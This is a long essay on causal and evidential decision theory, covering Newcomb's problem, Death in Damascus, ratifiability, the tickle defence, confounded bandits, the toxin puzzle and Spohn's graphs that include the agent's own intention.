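Most causal graphs have no variable for the laws of nature or for the state of the universe in 10 million BC. This omission is harmless in Cheryl's case. She could imagine that a small miracle in her brain causes her to eat a banana, or that a different arrangement of atoms long ago does. As long as the change doesn't affect her potassium level, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way.

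Ahmed's bets require a variable for L, because the payoffs depend on it. Suppose someone draws L and H as exogenous variables with arrows to the act, and gives H a probability of 0.5 independently of L. Intervening on the act removes those arrows and leaves the probabilities of L and H unchanged. Endorsing L then scores 0.99, and in Newcomb on the past, keeping the hand down is better by T. However, truncated factorisation gives a probability of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 to the case where L and H are true and the hand stays down, which the definition of H makes impossible. The graph therefore only appears to deliver the two verdicts that Elga proved incompatible.

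Pearl's assumption of autonomy fails here. If L is true, certain regularities hold everywhere without exception, including inside the agent, so nobody can override the mechanism that produces the act and leave L true. Anyone who uses this graph anyway is in effect adopting Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds.

Another modeller could treat L as a summary of everything that happens and draw arrows to it from H and from the act. Supposing a different act can then make L false, and denying L wins by 0.505 to 0.495, as on Lewis's ordering. Elga cites Adam Bales as sympathetic to the idea that choices influence the laws if laws are only summaries of regularities, though an arrow from a hand movement to a law of nature looks absurd. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) offers a theory of counterfactuals on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions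 would have been different, which supports the graph with exogenous laws. Both graphs therefore have philosophical defences, and the rules for using graphs don't decide between them.

So a graph avoids the problem when nothing the agent cares about depends on the laws or on the fine detail of the past, and only hides it when something does. Newcomb's problem can be of either kind. If the predictor relied on a questionnaire about broad character traits, a microscopic difference in the past would not change the forecast, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether the past or the laws stay fixed. But suppose she calculated her forecast from the exact physical state of the agent's brain on Monday. If the laws stay fixed, a different choice on Tuesday requires a different brain state on Monday and therefore a different forecast, so one-boxing is better. If a small miracle occurs on Tuesday, as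 removing the arrow from the predisposition to the act assumes, the forecast stays the same and two-boxing is better.

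## Whether the agent may predict its own act

An agent who believes that physical causes already determine her choice may also have evidence about what she will choose. In Newcomb's problem, she might know that nearly everyone with her training takes both boxes. If her model of the situation includes herself, it could apparently include a probability, such as 0.9, that she will take both. Several decision theorists think the model should not include such a probability, at least while she is deciding.

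Their view draws on a real difference between deciding and predicting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a volunteer with a chip in her brain that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict that she will go, even though she hasn't decided to. Someone who decides to walk also comes to expect that she will, but she expects it because of her reasons for walking, not because of evidence that she is likely to walk.

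### A model without act probabilities

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that a decision model must not include probabilities for the agent's acts. This principle covers only what the model treats as fully under the agent's control. If a model of a journey includes each step and whatever might get in the way, completing the journey is not an act in that model and can have a probability. Spohn accepts that he might say he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, but he takes this as a prediction about his circumstances, for instance that nobody will offer him 1,000 marks to do it. He considers the remark out of place once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

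His main argument is that an agent's probabilities for its own acts have no role in its decision. The agent works out what it expects from each act and picks the one it likes best, however likely it thought that choice was. CDT's formula seems to support this, since it has no term for the probability of the act.

Under this principle, a model can't contain an unconditional probability for anything that depends on the act, because that would imply a probability for the act itself. Suppose a traveller has a 90% chance of catching her train if she takes a taxi and a 30% chance if she walks. If she also thinks she has a 60% chance of catching it overall, her probability of taking the taxi must be (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

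Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, shows that if a decision model contains no probabilities for the agent's acts, those acts are exogenous, meaning that no arrows point into them. In a causal graph, a variable with parents needs a probability distribution conditional on those parents. If the predisposition in Newcomb's problem is a parent of the act, the model must include the probability of one-boxing given each predisposition. A model without such probabilities has a separate distribution over the other variables for each act, which is what Pearl's truncated factorisation produces by deleting the act's factor.

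This defends CDT's use of do(a) without requiring choices to be uncaused. An outside observer can still draw the arrow from the predisposition to the act, while the person choosing leaves it out because she is deciding, not forecasting. This also determines which arrows she omits, which settles part of what CDT leaves unspecified. But she must leave out the predictor's record too. If she thinks that the forecast matches her choice 99% of the time, and she has a probability for the forecast, she can calculate the probability of her choice, as the traveller could.

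### Bets on one's own acts

Isaac Levi summarized the principle as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and he and Spohn defended it with an argument about bets. Decision theorists often measure someone's probability for an event by the price at which she would buy or sell a bet on it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates why this method fails for an agent's own acts. Suppose that act B is better than act A by 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 yields a profit of 5, which exceeds B's advantage, so the agent should buy the bet and do A. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the profit is only 2, and the agent should decline. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so the agent's willingness to bet doesn't reveal a probability for A.

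Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that if an agent prefers A to B and can bet on doing A, it should pay any price up to the full prize, because it can do A and collect. Its probability for A, measured by the bets it should accept, is therefore 1. Levi also holds that an act is available only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so B is no longer available. The same reasoning eliminates every inferior option in every problem, so a theory of rational choice would have no options left to rule out.

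Rabinowicz replies that being willing to bet on A is different from being willing to both do A and bet on it. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she is unsure whether she will swerve. Levi answers that the agent controls the combination of acts, so there is no room for such doubts. But if the bet is part of the decision, its price no longer measures how likely the agent thought A was beforehand. Rabinowicz concludes that probabilities and betting rates can differ, which seems right. James Joyce agrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bet on one's own act can change the act's probability, much as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures.

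Rabinowicz answers the charge that act probabilities are useless by pointing out that the evidence for them doesn't disappear when deliberation starts. A person who thought on Monday that she would probably two-box on Tuesday may still remember on Tuesday why she thought so. The probabilities could also save her effort, since she needn't spend long on an unattractive option she is unlikely to take.

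Joyce agrees with Spohn that CDT doesn't need act probabilities, but he thinks an agent may have them while it deliberates. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) argues that beliefs about one's immediate acts are unusual because they are so closely tied to what causes the acts. A person who makes up her mind to take one box gains strong evidence that she will take one box, whatever the statistics about people like her. Her beliefs about her own acts therefore needn't match the evidence she had before deciding.

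In 2007, Levi was less opposed to self-prediction than his slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" suggests. He allowed that a deliberating agent could coherently assign probabilities to its options, but called them "a useless epiphenomenon". *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) proposes several uses for them, and *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds no good argument for a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation. The best reason to doubt that these probabilities are useless is that CDT's advice depends on them in at least one decision problem.

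### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced this problem in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay where he is or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and will go there whatever happens. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a version in which the man values his life at $1,000, the journey costs $1 and Death's predictions are perfect.

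| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

The causal graph resembles the one for Newcomb's problem, with the man's predisposition as a common cause of his act and Death's destination. Intervening on the act leaves the probabilities of the two destinations as they were. But those probabilities depend on what the man expects to do. If s is his probability of staying, then s is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus, and CDT gives:

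- Stay: 1,000(1 − s)
- Flee: 999s − (1 − s) = 1,000s − 1

If he is 90% confident that he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so he should flee. If he is only 10% confident that he will stay, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99, so he should stay. The advice reverses when his confidence that he will stay crosses 50.05%.

The graph, the decision node and the intervention are the same throughout, so to apply CDT the modeller must also specify the agent's probability for its own act. This probability also affects the expected utilities in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't change CDT's recommendation there, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the agent expects.

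Banning act probabilities doesn't remove this input. The man needs a probability for Death's destination to compare his options, and because he knows that Death is always right, he can infer from that probability how likely he is to stay. Without a probability for the destination, he can't use CDT to choose.

Levi also defends a weaker claim, that a deliberating agent can't be certain which option it will choose. This fits the case better. If the man is certain that he will stay, CDT tells him to flee, so he can't both follow CDT and be right. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses a similar agent, which does the opposite of whatever it predicts it will do.

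EDT avoids this problem. It values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1, since Death will be waiting in whichever city the man chooses, so he should stay. Functional decision theory also recommends staying. Causal decision theorists have tried to repair their theory rather than adopt either alternative.

### Choices that survive being made

Richard Jeffrey suggested that an agent should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best given the probabilities the agent would have once the decision was final. Paul Weirich and William Harper combined this idea with CDT's formula.

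In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. Someone who has settled on one box would still gain $1,000 by switching to both, and would then have no reason to switch back.

In Death in Damascus, neither choice is ratifiable, because once the man has decided to stay, he would gain $999 by fleeing, and once he has decided to flee, he would gain $1,001 by staying. He may do better if he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict. If the journey is free and he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, deciding to toss the coin gives him no reason to prefer one city to the other.

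Other problems have too many ratifiable choices. In Fusco's Hoboken case, a predictor has left a man either $10 in Hoboken or $15 in Secaucus. Going to either town is ratifiable, because once he has settled on a town, he expects the money to be there.

J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose comparing options by their degree of ratifiability. An option's degree is its expected utility minus that of the alternative, both calculated assuming the agent takes that option. In Death in Damascus, staying scores 0 − 999 = −999 and fleeing scores −1 − 1,000 = −1,001, so the man should stay. Jack Spencer objects that in some problems this rule forbids an option that the agent will take and that has the best prospects, given the evidence that taking it provides.

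Ratifiability requires relatively little of the self-model. The man needs to know what he would believe about Death after each decision, but he doesn't need a probability for either decision. Jeffrey's own version also requires the model to distinguish a decision from the act that normally follows it, because the agent has to consider deciding on one box and then taking both.

Jeffrey hoped that ratifiability would let EDT reach CDT's verdicts without using causal notions. This works in Newcomb's problem if the act provides no further evidence about the forecast once the decision is known. But if the predictor also foresees slips between decision and act, taking both boxes after deciding to take one is still evidence that the opaque box is empty. Jeffrey later accepted that ratifiability doesn't always make EDT agree with CDT.

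### Deliberating until credences settle

In the other main repair, the man treats his first calculation as new evidence. Suppose he starts 90% confident that he will stay, then calculates that fleeing is worth much more. He believes he follows CDT, so he should now be less confident that he will stay, and therefore less confident that Death will be in Damascus. This changes the values of his options, so he has to calculate again.

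If his confidence in staying falls to 0.7, staying is worth $300 and fleeing $699. At 0.55 the figures are $450 and $549. If he adjusts gradually, he will reach 0.5005, where each option is worth $499.50 and he has no reason to revise further. Brian Skyrms developed this model of deliberation, and Frank Arntzenius and Joyce later used it to defend CDT. Joyce permits either act at this equilibrium, whereas Arntzenius holds that CDT determines what the man should believe there but not which city he should choose.

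*Cheating Death in Damascus* objects that Joyce's version of CDT sometimes lets the man pay a dollar to die in Aleppo when he could die in Damascus for free. At equilibrium, though, his probabilities give him about an even chance of escaping if he flees. The objection is that CDT's way of supposing an act sets aside what he knows about Death's record. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object instead that deliberation ought to end with the choice of an option.

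This repair needs a much richer self-model than ratifiability does. The agent must have an unconditional probability for each act, know that its acts tend to follow its calculations, and have a rule for adjusting its probabilities after each calculation. It also needs starting probabilities, and in some problems these determine which act it chooses. In the Hoboken case, staying and leaving are equally good when the man is 60% confident that he will stay. If he starts at 75%, as Fusco supposed, he ends up staying, but if he starts at 50%, he leaves. So two people with the same graph, utilities and way of deliberating can choose differently because they started with different expectations about what they would do.

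### Knowing the causes of one's choice

An agent may know why it is inclined to act as well as how likely it is to act. Ellery Eells argued that knowing why makes EDT agree with CDT. He thought that any hidden factor linking a person's choice to the forecast in Newcomb's problem must influence the choice through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the hidden factor. The probability of each forecast is then the same whichever option she considers, so EDT also favours taking both boxes. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", after the inner feeling that reveals the cause.

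In Cheryl's case, suppose that her potassium deficiency affects her eating only by giving her a craving, which she has with probability 0.9 on days when she is deficient and 0.1 on other days. If she notices the craving, her probability for a migraine rises to about 0.65, whether or not she then eats the banana. With the utilities used earlier, eating scores about −12.1 and abstaining about −13.1, so under EDT she should now eat. On days without a craving, the probability of a migraine is about 0.12, and eating is again better by 1.

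The argument fails if the deficiency also influences her in a way she can't detect. Suppose that, among people with the craving, those with the deficiency give in 90% of the time and the others half the time. Giving in then raises the probability she assigns to a migraine to about 0.74, while resisting lowers it to about 0.35. Eating the banana scores −13.8 and abstaining −7.0, so abstaining is again the better option under EDT.

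Critics have described several ways such a gap could arise. David Lewis and John Pollock pointed out that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them. Paul Horwich added that someone could know her beliefs and desires but not how they produce her choice. She might doubt, for instance, that she maximises expected utility, and her choice would then be evidence about the kind of decision-maker she is. Eells responded with an account in which the agent updates on its own deliberation as it deliberates. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* develops that approach using Skyrms's model, but EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides.

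Too much self-knowledge also causes trouble. If a person knows exactly what she believes and wants, and is certain that she will do whatever this favours, she can work out her act in advance. Her probability for every other act is then zero, and EDT can't evaluate it, as Soares and Fallenstein warned for deterministic agents. The tickle defence therefore needs an agent that knows enough about its motives to screen off the hidden cause, but is not yet certain what it will do. (Spohn himself later made room for act probabilities, in graphs that contain the agent's own decision.)

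### A casino that exploits inclinations

Self-knowledge of this kind is useful to a follower of CDT as well. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time. Sober gamblers are drawn to machine 1 when the lights are off and to machine 2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers are drawn the other way. The gamblers are unaware of this pattern, but the casino has discovered it and sets the chance of winning accordingly. The bold figures are for the machine that the gambler is drawn to:

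| | Sober, lights off | Sober, lights blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, lights blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, the average of 10% and 20%. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors test the machines by paying people to play one chosen at random. Each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time in these tests, and the casino passes. But a gambler who always plays the machine she is not drawn to wins 45% of the time, the average of 50% and 40%.

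The usual causal query, P(win | do(machine)), is 0.3 for both machines, so a gambler who relies on it has no reason to prefer either. Nor does she learn anything useful by watching which machines other people choose, since players of both machines win 15% of the time. What she needs to know is how likely she would be to win on machine 2, given that she was about to play machine 1. Bareinboim and colleagues write this query as

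E(Yₐ | X = x)

where x is the machine she is inclined to play, a is the machine she finally plays, and Yₐ is 1 if she would win on machine a and 0 if she would not. They call the rule of choosing the a with the highest value the "regret decision criterion".

The gambler can calculate this by combining the two sets of results. Half of all gamblers are drawn to machine 2 and win on it 15% of the time. Let q be the rate at which the other half, who are drawn to machine 1, would win on machine 2. The randomised trial found an overall rate of 30% for machine 2, so 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q = 0.30, and q = 0.45. This algebra is not enough if there are more than two machines, so Bareinboim and colleagues would then stop gamblers just before they play, record which machine they were about to choose, and assign each a machine at random.

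They also ran 1,000 simulations of the casino, each with 1,000 plays. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the player's inclination averaged about 150 fewer wins than the best possible strategy, which was no better than choosing at random. When the algorithm took the inclination into account, the shortfall dropped to about 11 wins. A version that also used the known 15% win rates, and favoured whichever machine looked better based on them, reduced it to about 1.

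In a second casino, the two simpler queries lead to different choices. People who follow their inclinations win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but in a randomised trial machine 2 does slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. Here too, the gambler should play the machine she is not drawn to. She then wins 60% of the time when she is drawn to machine 1 and 30% when drawn to machine 2, or 45% overall.

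A causal decision theorist can accept all this without changing the formula, because the gambler's inclination is something she has observed. If the graph has one variable for the inclination and another for the final act, she conditions on the inclination and intervenes on the act. If it has a single variable for "the choice", the same calculation becomes a counterfactual about what would happen if she chose differently from how she was about to. A modeller who leaves out the inclination gets the 30% figure, and the gambler loses money she could have won.

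EDT agrees with CDT here, as long as the gambler's inclination already reveals everything her final choice could reveal about her drunkenness or the lights. The inclination is the tickle in Eells's argument. It is also stable evidence, because going against it doesn't change what the machine has detected. If Death had forecast only his first inclination, the man in Damascus could also benefit from going against it. He would notice that he was inclined to stay, pay a dollar to travel to Aleppo, and live. But Death has forecast where he will end up, so as soon as he becomes inclined to flee, he has evidence that Death is on the way to Aleppo.

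## Spohn's graphs that contain the agent's own decision

Spohn adds a variable for the agent's intention to the causal graph and argues that CDT then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. This is similar to how the gamblers in the casino could improve their odds by treating their own inclinations as a variable in the graph. Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 and accepted the usual explanation that two-boxers end up poorer because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. He later came to find this explanation "self-pitying". He still rejects EDT and backwards causation, so he has to derive one-boxing from ordinary causal relations between the agent's intention, her act and the forecast.

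### The toxin puzzle

Spohn begins with the puzzle from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), which he thinks makes his point more clearly than Newcomb's problem does. In Spohn's version, a scientist (an eccentric billionaire in Kavka's) asks a woman one evening to form the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, she gets $10,000, whatever she does at noon.

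Suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. By noon the scanner has already given its reading, so drinking would cost her the equivalent of $1,000 and gain her nothing. Because she can foresee this in the evening, it seems she can't honestly intend to drink.

The plain causal graph has an arrow from drinking to the illness and another from the scanner's reading to the payment, and nothing connects the two pairs. If c is the probability that the scanner finds the intention, drinking is worth $10,000c − $1,000 and not drinking is worth $10,000c. If we add an arrow from drinking to the reading and the scanner is perfect, drinking is worth $9,000 and not drinking is worth nothing. The added arrow runs backward in time, from noon to the previous midnight. Spohn agrees that drinking doesn't cause the reading, but argues that the arrow can legitimately stand in for something the graph leaves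 out.

It has left out the intention. Each value of Spohn's intention variable is an entire decision situation, meaning a set of beliefs and desires together with the decision they lead to. If the woman makes up her mind only at noon, her intention causes the drinking but not the reading, and she should not drink. If she makes up her mind before midnight, her intention causes both. She should then decide to drink, since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, and at noon she drinks without reconsidering.

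For Spohn, making up one's mind includes keeping to the decision until the time comes and refusing to reconsider it. A machine could do this by storing its decision and never recalculating, but it is less clear that a rational person could. David Gauthier argued that she could, and that drinking the toxin is rational because it belongs to the commitment that makes her life go best. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticises Gauthier's solution and a related one by Edward McClennen, both of which depend on how rationally forming an intention is connected to rationally carrying it out.

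### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has the same pair of plain graphs, and Spohn matches each with a "reflexive" graph, his term for one that includes the intention. In all four graphs, the act and the forecast together determine the payoff, so the table lists only the other arrows.

| Graph | Other arrows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, standard | None | Two boxes |
| Plain, with a backward arrow | Act → forecast | One box |
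| Reflexive, Eells's version | Hidden factor → intention → act; hidden factor → forecast | Two boxes |
| Reflexive, Spohn's version | Intention → act; intention → forecast | One box |

Eells's tickle defence relies on a version of the graph in which the hidden factor, which Eells left unspecified, influences the act only through the intention. A person who knows her intention should therefore take both boxes.

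Spohn accepts this argument for Eells's graph. His "shamefully simple" suggestion is that the intention itself might cause both the act and the forecast. If a person's decision to take one box leads the predictor to put the million in the box, she should decide to take one box and then do so.

In a reflexive graph, every act variable must have exactly one parent, an intention variable, and every intention variable must cause at least one act. Spohn explains the first requirement with the example of losing his glasses. The ideal plan would be to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. An agent can make its acts depend only on what it knows when it acts, and Spohn follows Eells in assuming that it always knows its own decision situation.

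Spohn deliberately leaves out some further rules that might seem natural. He does not require an intention to come immediately before the act, since people decide on holidays months ahead. He also allows an intention to have effects besides the act, as when people reveal what they intend through their expressions and gestures. He says his whole argument "stands and falls" with the possibility of such side effects. This assumption is modest, and it holds in the toxin puzzle because the puzzle stipulates a scanner that detects intentions.

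### Removing a variable

A reflexive graph contains a variable for the decision that the agent is using the graph to make. One variable in the model of the agent's situation therefore has that same situation as a value, but a model can't contain all of itself. To avoid this circularity, Spohn has the agent remove the variable for its present intention, which leaves an ordinary decision model with acts and outcomes. The agent then applies the usual formula to that model.

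To see how one removes a variable, start with graphs that contain no decisions. Removing a variable C while preserving the correlations among the rest may require new arrows in three cases:

- If A causes C and C causes B, an arrow now runs from A to B.
- If C causes both A and B, an arrow now runs from whichever of them happens earlier to the other.
- If C causes both D and B, with D earlier than B, then any other cause of D that is also earlier than B gets an arrow to B.

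Cheryl's potassium deficiency illustrates the second case. It causes her to eat bananas and to get migraines. Removing the deficiency from the graph leaves an arrow from the banana to the migraine, because she eats the banana first. If a sale at the fruit shop also makes her eat bananas, the third case adds an arrow from the sale to the migraine, because if she has eaten a banana, news of a sale makes it less likely that a deficiency was the reason, and so makes a migraine less likely.

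Spohn proves that the smaller graph fits the probabilities of the remaining variables, provided that no variables in the original graph are independent merely because the probabilities happen to cancel out. But the smaller graph need not give the right results for interventions. Cheryl's is the rival graph discussed earlier, in which bananas appear to cause migraines. If she read its arrow as an ordinary causal arrow, she would give up bananas needlessly. Spohn says that an arrow in a reduced graph may represent a direct influence, a longer chain whose intermediate variables have been removed, or a common cause that has been removed.

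### The direction of one arrow

When the removed variable is the agent's present intention, Spohn changes the rule for common causes. His full procedure, which he calls "truncated reduction", has the following steps:

1. Remove the intention variable, and draw an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects.
2. Draw an arrow from the act to every other effect of the intention, even if that effect happens before the act.
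3. Erase all arrows into the act, as in Pearl's procedure.

In Eells's graph, the intention has no effects apart from the act. Removing the intention leaves an arrow from the hidden factor to the act, and the last step erases that arrow. The act and the forecast are then unconnected, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. Cheryl's case works the same way if her deficiency influences her decision to eat a banana and the decision has no side effects. She should eat the banana, which is also the usual CDT answer.

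In Spohn's graph, the second step adds an arrow from the act to the forecast. The last step keeps this arrow because it points away from the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

The verdict depends entirely on which way Spohn draws this arrow. If the arrow instead followed the order of events, as in the original rule, it would run from the forecast to the act, because the forecast comes first. The last step would then erase it, and two-boxing would again be better by $1,000.

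Spohn made this change because he thinks it shouldn't matter when a side effect of the intention occurs. Suppose the toxin puzzle has a second scanner, which examines the woman an hour after noon and detects a lasting trace of the intention she had the night before. Neither scanner responds to the drinking. Under the original rule, the arrow between the drinking and the midnight reading would point into the drinking and be removed, while the arrow between the drinking and the afternoon reading would point out of it and remain. She should then drink if the afternoon scanner controlled the payment but not if the midnight scanner did, which is arbitrary, as Spohn says.

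But one could also treat both scanners alike by first erasing the arrow from the intention to the drinking and then removing the intention. Neither scanner's reading would then be connected to the drinking, so the woman should not drink, whichever scanner controls the payment. This amounts to applying Pearl's do(a) to the complete reflexive graph, and in Newcomb's problem it leads to two-boxing.

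Spohn calls his rule the only way to treat the arrows uniformly while keeping the information that the act and the side effect have a common cause. The alternative rule also treats the arrows uniformly, so his argument depends on the requirement to keep that information. A two-boxer thinks that an agent should ignore this kind of information when choosing an act. Two causal decision theorists could therefore accept the same reflexive graph and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because they perform the same two operations in a different order.

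One could reach Spohn's conclusion more directly by making the intention the decision node. If people always do what they intend, setting the intention in his graph gives the same payoffs without a backward arrow. But the agent would then be choosing an intention rather than an act. Spohn wants the act to remain the option, so he has to transfer the intention's influence on the forecast to the act.

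### A gene and a desire

Spohn's theory resembles EDT in letting the agent treat its act as if it affected something it doesn't cause. He says the two differ because he allows this only when the intention itself is the common cause, and because every arrow in his reflexive graphs stands for ordinary causation. He illustrates the difference with two stories in which smoking is harmless.

In one story, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. This corresponds to Eells's graph, and Spohn gives CDT's usual verdict that someone with the desire should smoke, because abstaining would not remove the gene. In the other story, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. Here Spohn thinks one should not smoke, and should not even want to.

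Suppose a cigarette is worth 1 and cancer −100, and the desire to smoke raises the probability of cancer from 1% to 11%. If people smoke exactly when they have the desire, Spohn's procedure gives smoking a value of 1 − 11 = −10 and abstaining a value of −1, so one should abstain. However, someone who already has the desire has an 11% probability of cancer whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −10 to her and abstaining is worth −11.

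Spohn says that a rational person who knew about the desire's side effects wouldn't have it. His verdict makes sense as advice about which desires to have if one can still control them, but people usually can't reason themselves out of a craving.

The same difficulty affects Newcomb's problem. Spohn requires the agent to know its present decision situation with certainty. Suppose a person has intended to take one box since before the forecast, and knows this. In Spohn's graph the intention is the only link between the act and the forecast, so once she knows her intention, she learns nothing more about the forecast from her act. Her probability that the million is in the box is 0.99 whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $991,000. Eells's argument for two-boxing thus applies to Spohn's graph as well as Eells's.

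Spohn avoids this result by having the agent set aside her knowledge of her intention, and everything that follows from that knowledge, before she calculates. He argues that this knowledge plays no part in determining which act is best, which continues his earlier view that probabilities for one's own acts have no role in a decision. This view is reasonable for someone who is still deciding, since she can't use the result of her deliberation as a premise in it. It is harder to defend for someone who decided last week, because she remembers her decision as she remembers any other fact about the past, and it is unclear why she should ignore it.

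### Having been committed all along

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision, but nobody in Newcomb's problem does. The agent may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, after the predictor has made the forecast. If she decides only then, her intention can't have caused the forecast, so Spohn's graph is wrong for her case.

Spohn replies that she may begin to deliberate at that point without beginning to decide. Perhaps she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by thinking about it. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered the question. A rational person could be committed to one-boxing in the same way, and the predictor could detect the commitment by observing how consistently rational she is. Spohn admits that this sounds strange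 and may be the weak part of his account, but he insists that it is the only one.

The comparison with beliefs is partly helpful, because people do sometimes discover while deliberating that they had already decided. But the person's answer about polar bears follows from other things she believes about bears and Africa. A commitment to one-boxing could follow from her rationality in the same way only if one-boxing were already the rational choice. Spohn's graph was supposed to establish that one-boxing is rational, but the graph is accurate only if she has the commitment.

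Suppose she thinks about the boxes and discovers that she was committed to taking both. The forecast almost certainly reflected this, so the opaque box is probably empty. Spohn can say that she has been irrational all her life, but his argument gives her no way to become richer now. If she changes her mind at the last moment and takes only the opaque box, she will probably get nothing.

Spohn's account at least makes the choice of graph depend partly on a fact about the agent. His graph describes her correctly if she formed the intention before the forecast and it influenced the predictor, while Eells's does if she formed it afterwards. In the toxin puzzle, one could check this with the scanner. For a commitment she has never thought about, it is hard to say what would count as a check, other than waiting to see what she does.

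Even the toxin puzzle requires choosing how many decisions the graph should contain. Spohn gives each act only one intention as its parent, because his graphs represent the agent's own perspective and he argues that an agent who expects to decide again about the same act hasn't yet decided. An outside observer could still count two decisions when someone changes her mind. In Spohn's example, a woman sincerely promises to marry her fiancé and, two weeks later, just as sincerely no longer wants to.

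The woman in the toxin puzzle might well expect to decide again at noon, when she will be able to think and not drinking will be better by $1,000. If the graph has an intention variable at noon, which is the parent of the drinking, then what she did the evening before wasn't a decision in Spohn's sense, and she won't get the money. If the graph has only the evening's intention, she drinks and gets the money.

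A decision rule for agents who face several decisions might help here, but Spohn writes that he doesn't know the correct one and thinks nobody does. He sketches a rule that starts with the last decision and works backwards, while letting the agent settle a whole course of action at once. He regards the details as irrelevant to these two puzzles because his model of each contains only one decision. Someone who thinks the woman has to decide again at noon will reject that model.

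### Decisions as extended processes

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, offer Spohn a "friendly amendment". They share his conclusion but think it artificial to place the decision at the moment when the predictor examines the person. They treat a decision as a process that starts before the forecast and ends when the person takes one box or two. The first stage of this process is the common cause of the forecast and the act, and the person can change her mind several times during it without becoming unpredictable.

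Viger and colleagues compare a decision to a golf swing. The ball has already left the club when the golfer follows through, so the follow-through can't affect its flight. A golfer with an injured shoulder might therefore plan to swing hard and stop as soon as she has hit the ball. She would keep hitting bad shots, because people can't produce the first half of a good swing without the second half. Similarly, they argue, a person can't reliably convince the predictor that she is a one-boxer unless she will follow through by taking one box. If she plans to switch at the last minute, the predictor will usually detect signs of that plan too.

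This is a good argument against planning to deceive the predictor, but it is less persuasive as advice to someone who has reached the boxes. If the golfer stops her arm after a perfect hit, she spares her shoulder and the ball still lands in the same place. Viger and colleagues would reply that a rational person can't stop halfway. They hold that a decision is rational only if it coheres with the rest of a person's mental states, and a sudden switch from one box to two would be inconsistent with her psychological history. They therefore reject Lewis's idea that the nearest world in which a one-boxer takes both boxes shares our past, and so still has the million in the box. They think the opaque box would have been empty.

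But coherence alone doesn't favour taking one box. The philosophy student in Viger and colleagues' vignette, whose classmates scoff at one-boxers, has coherent attitudes that lead her to take both. If a sudden switch is irrational for a committed one-boxer, it should be irrational for her too. To criticise her, they have to say that she should have had different attitudes in the first place, which was also Spohn's advice to the smoker.

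They do think the connection between the person and the forecast matters. They agree that if a player falls ill and a friend whom nobody has examined takes her place, the friend should take both boxes. They also describe a variant in which opening the box with the $1,000 triggers a mechanism that, 99% of the time, drops the million through a trapdoor. Taking the $1,000 first then has an expected payoff of $11,000, the same as two-boxing in the original problem, and they suspect that few two-boxers would be tempted. They consider Newcomb's problem closer to this variant than two-boxers admit. A two-boxer can answer that opening the box causes the loss in the variant but not in the original problem, and that CDT was designed to reflect this difference.

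Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also replies to Spohn and favors taking one box. He adds non-causal knowledge to causal models, which he considers more intuitive and closer to Nozick's original story. A separate notation for this knowledge is attractive because Spohn's reduced graph uses the same kind of arrow for the act's influence on the payoff and for its correlation with the forecast.

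Two-boxers who hold the view, discussed by Stern, that a genuine choice has no causes in the model could accept Spohn's graph as a description of how a person comes to take one box or two. But they could deny that she is still choosing when she carries out an intention she formed long before. Spohn could agree that the act involves no new choice. He would say that she chose earlier, when her choice could still influence the forecast.

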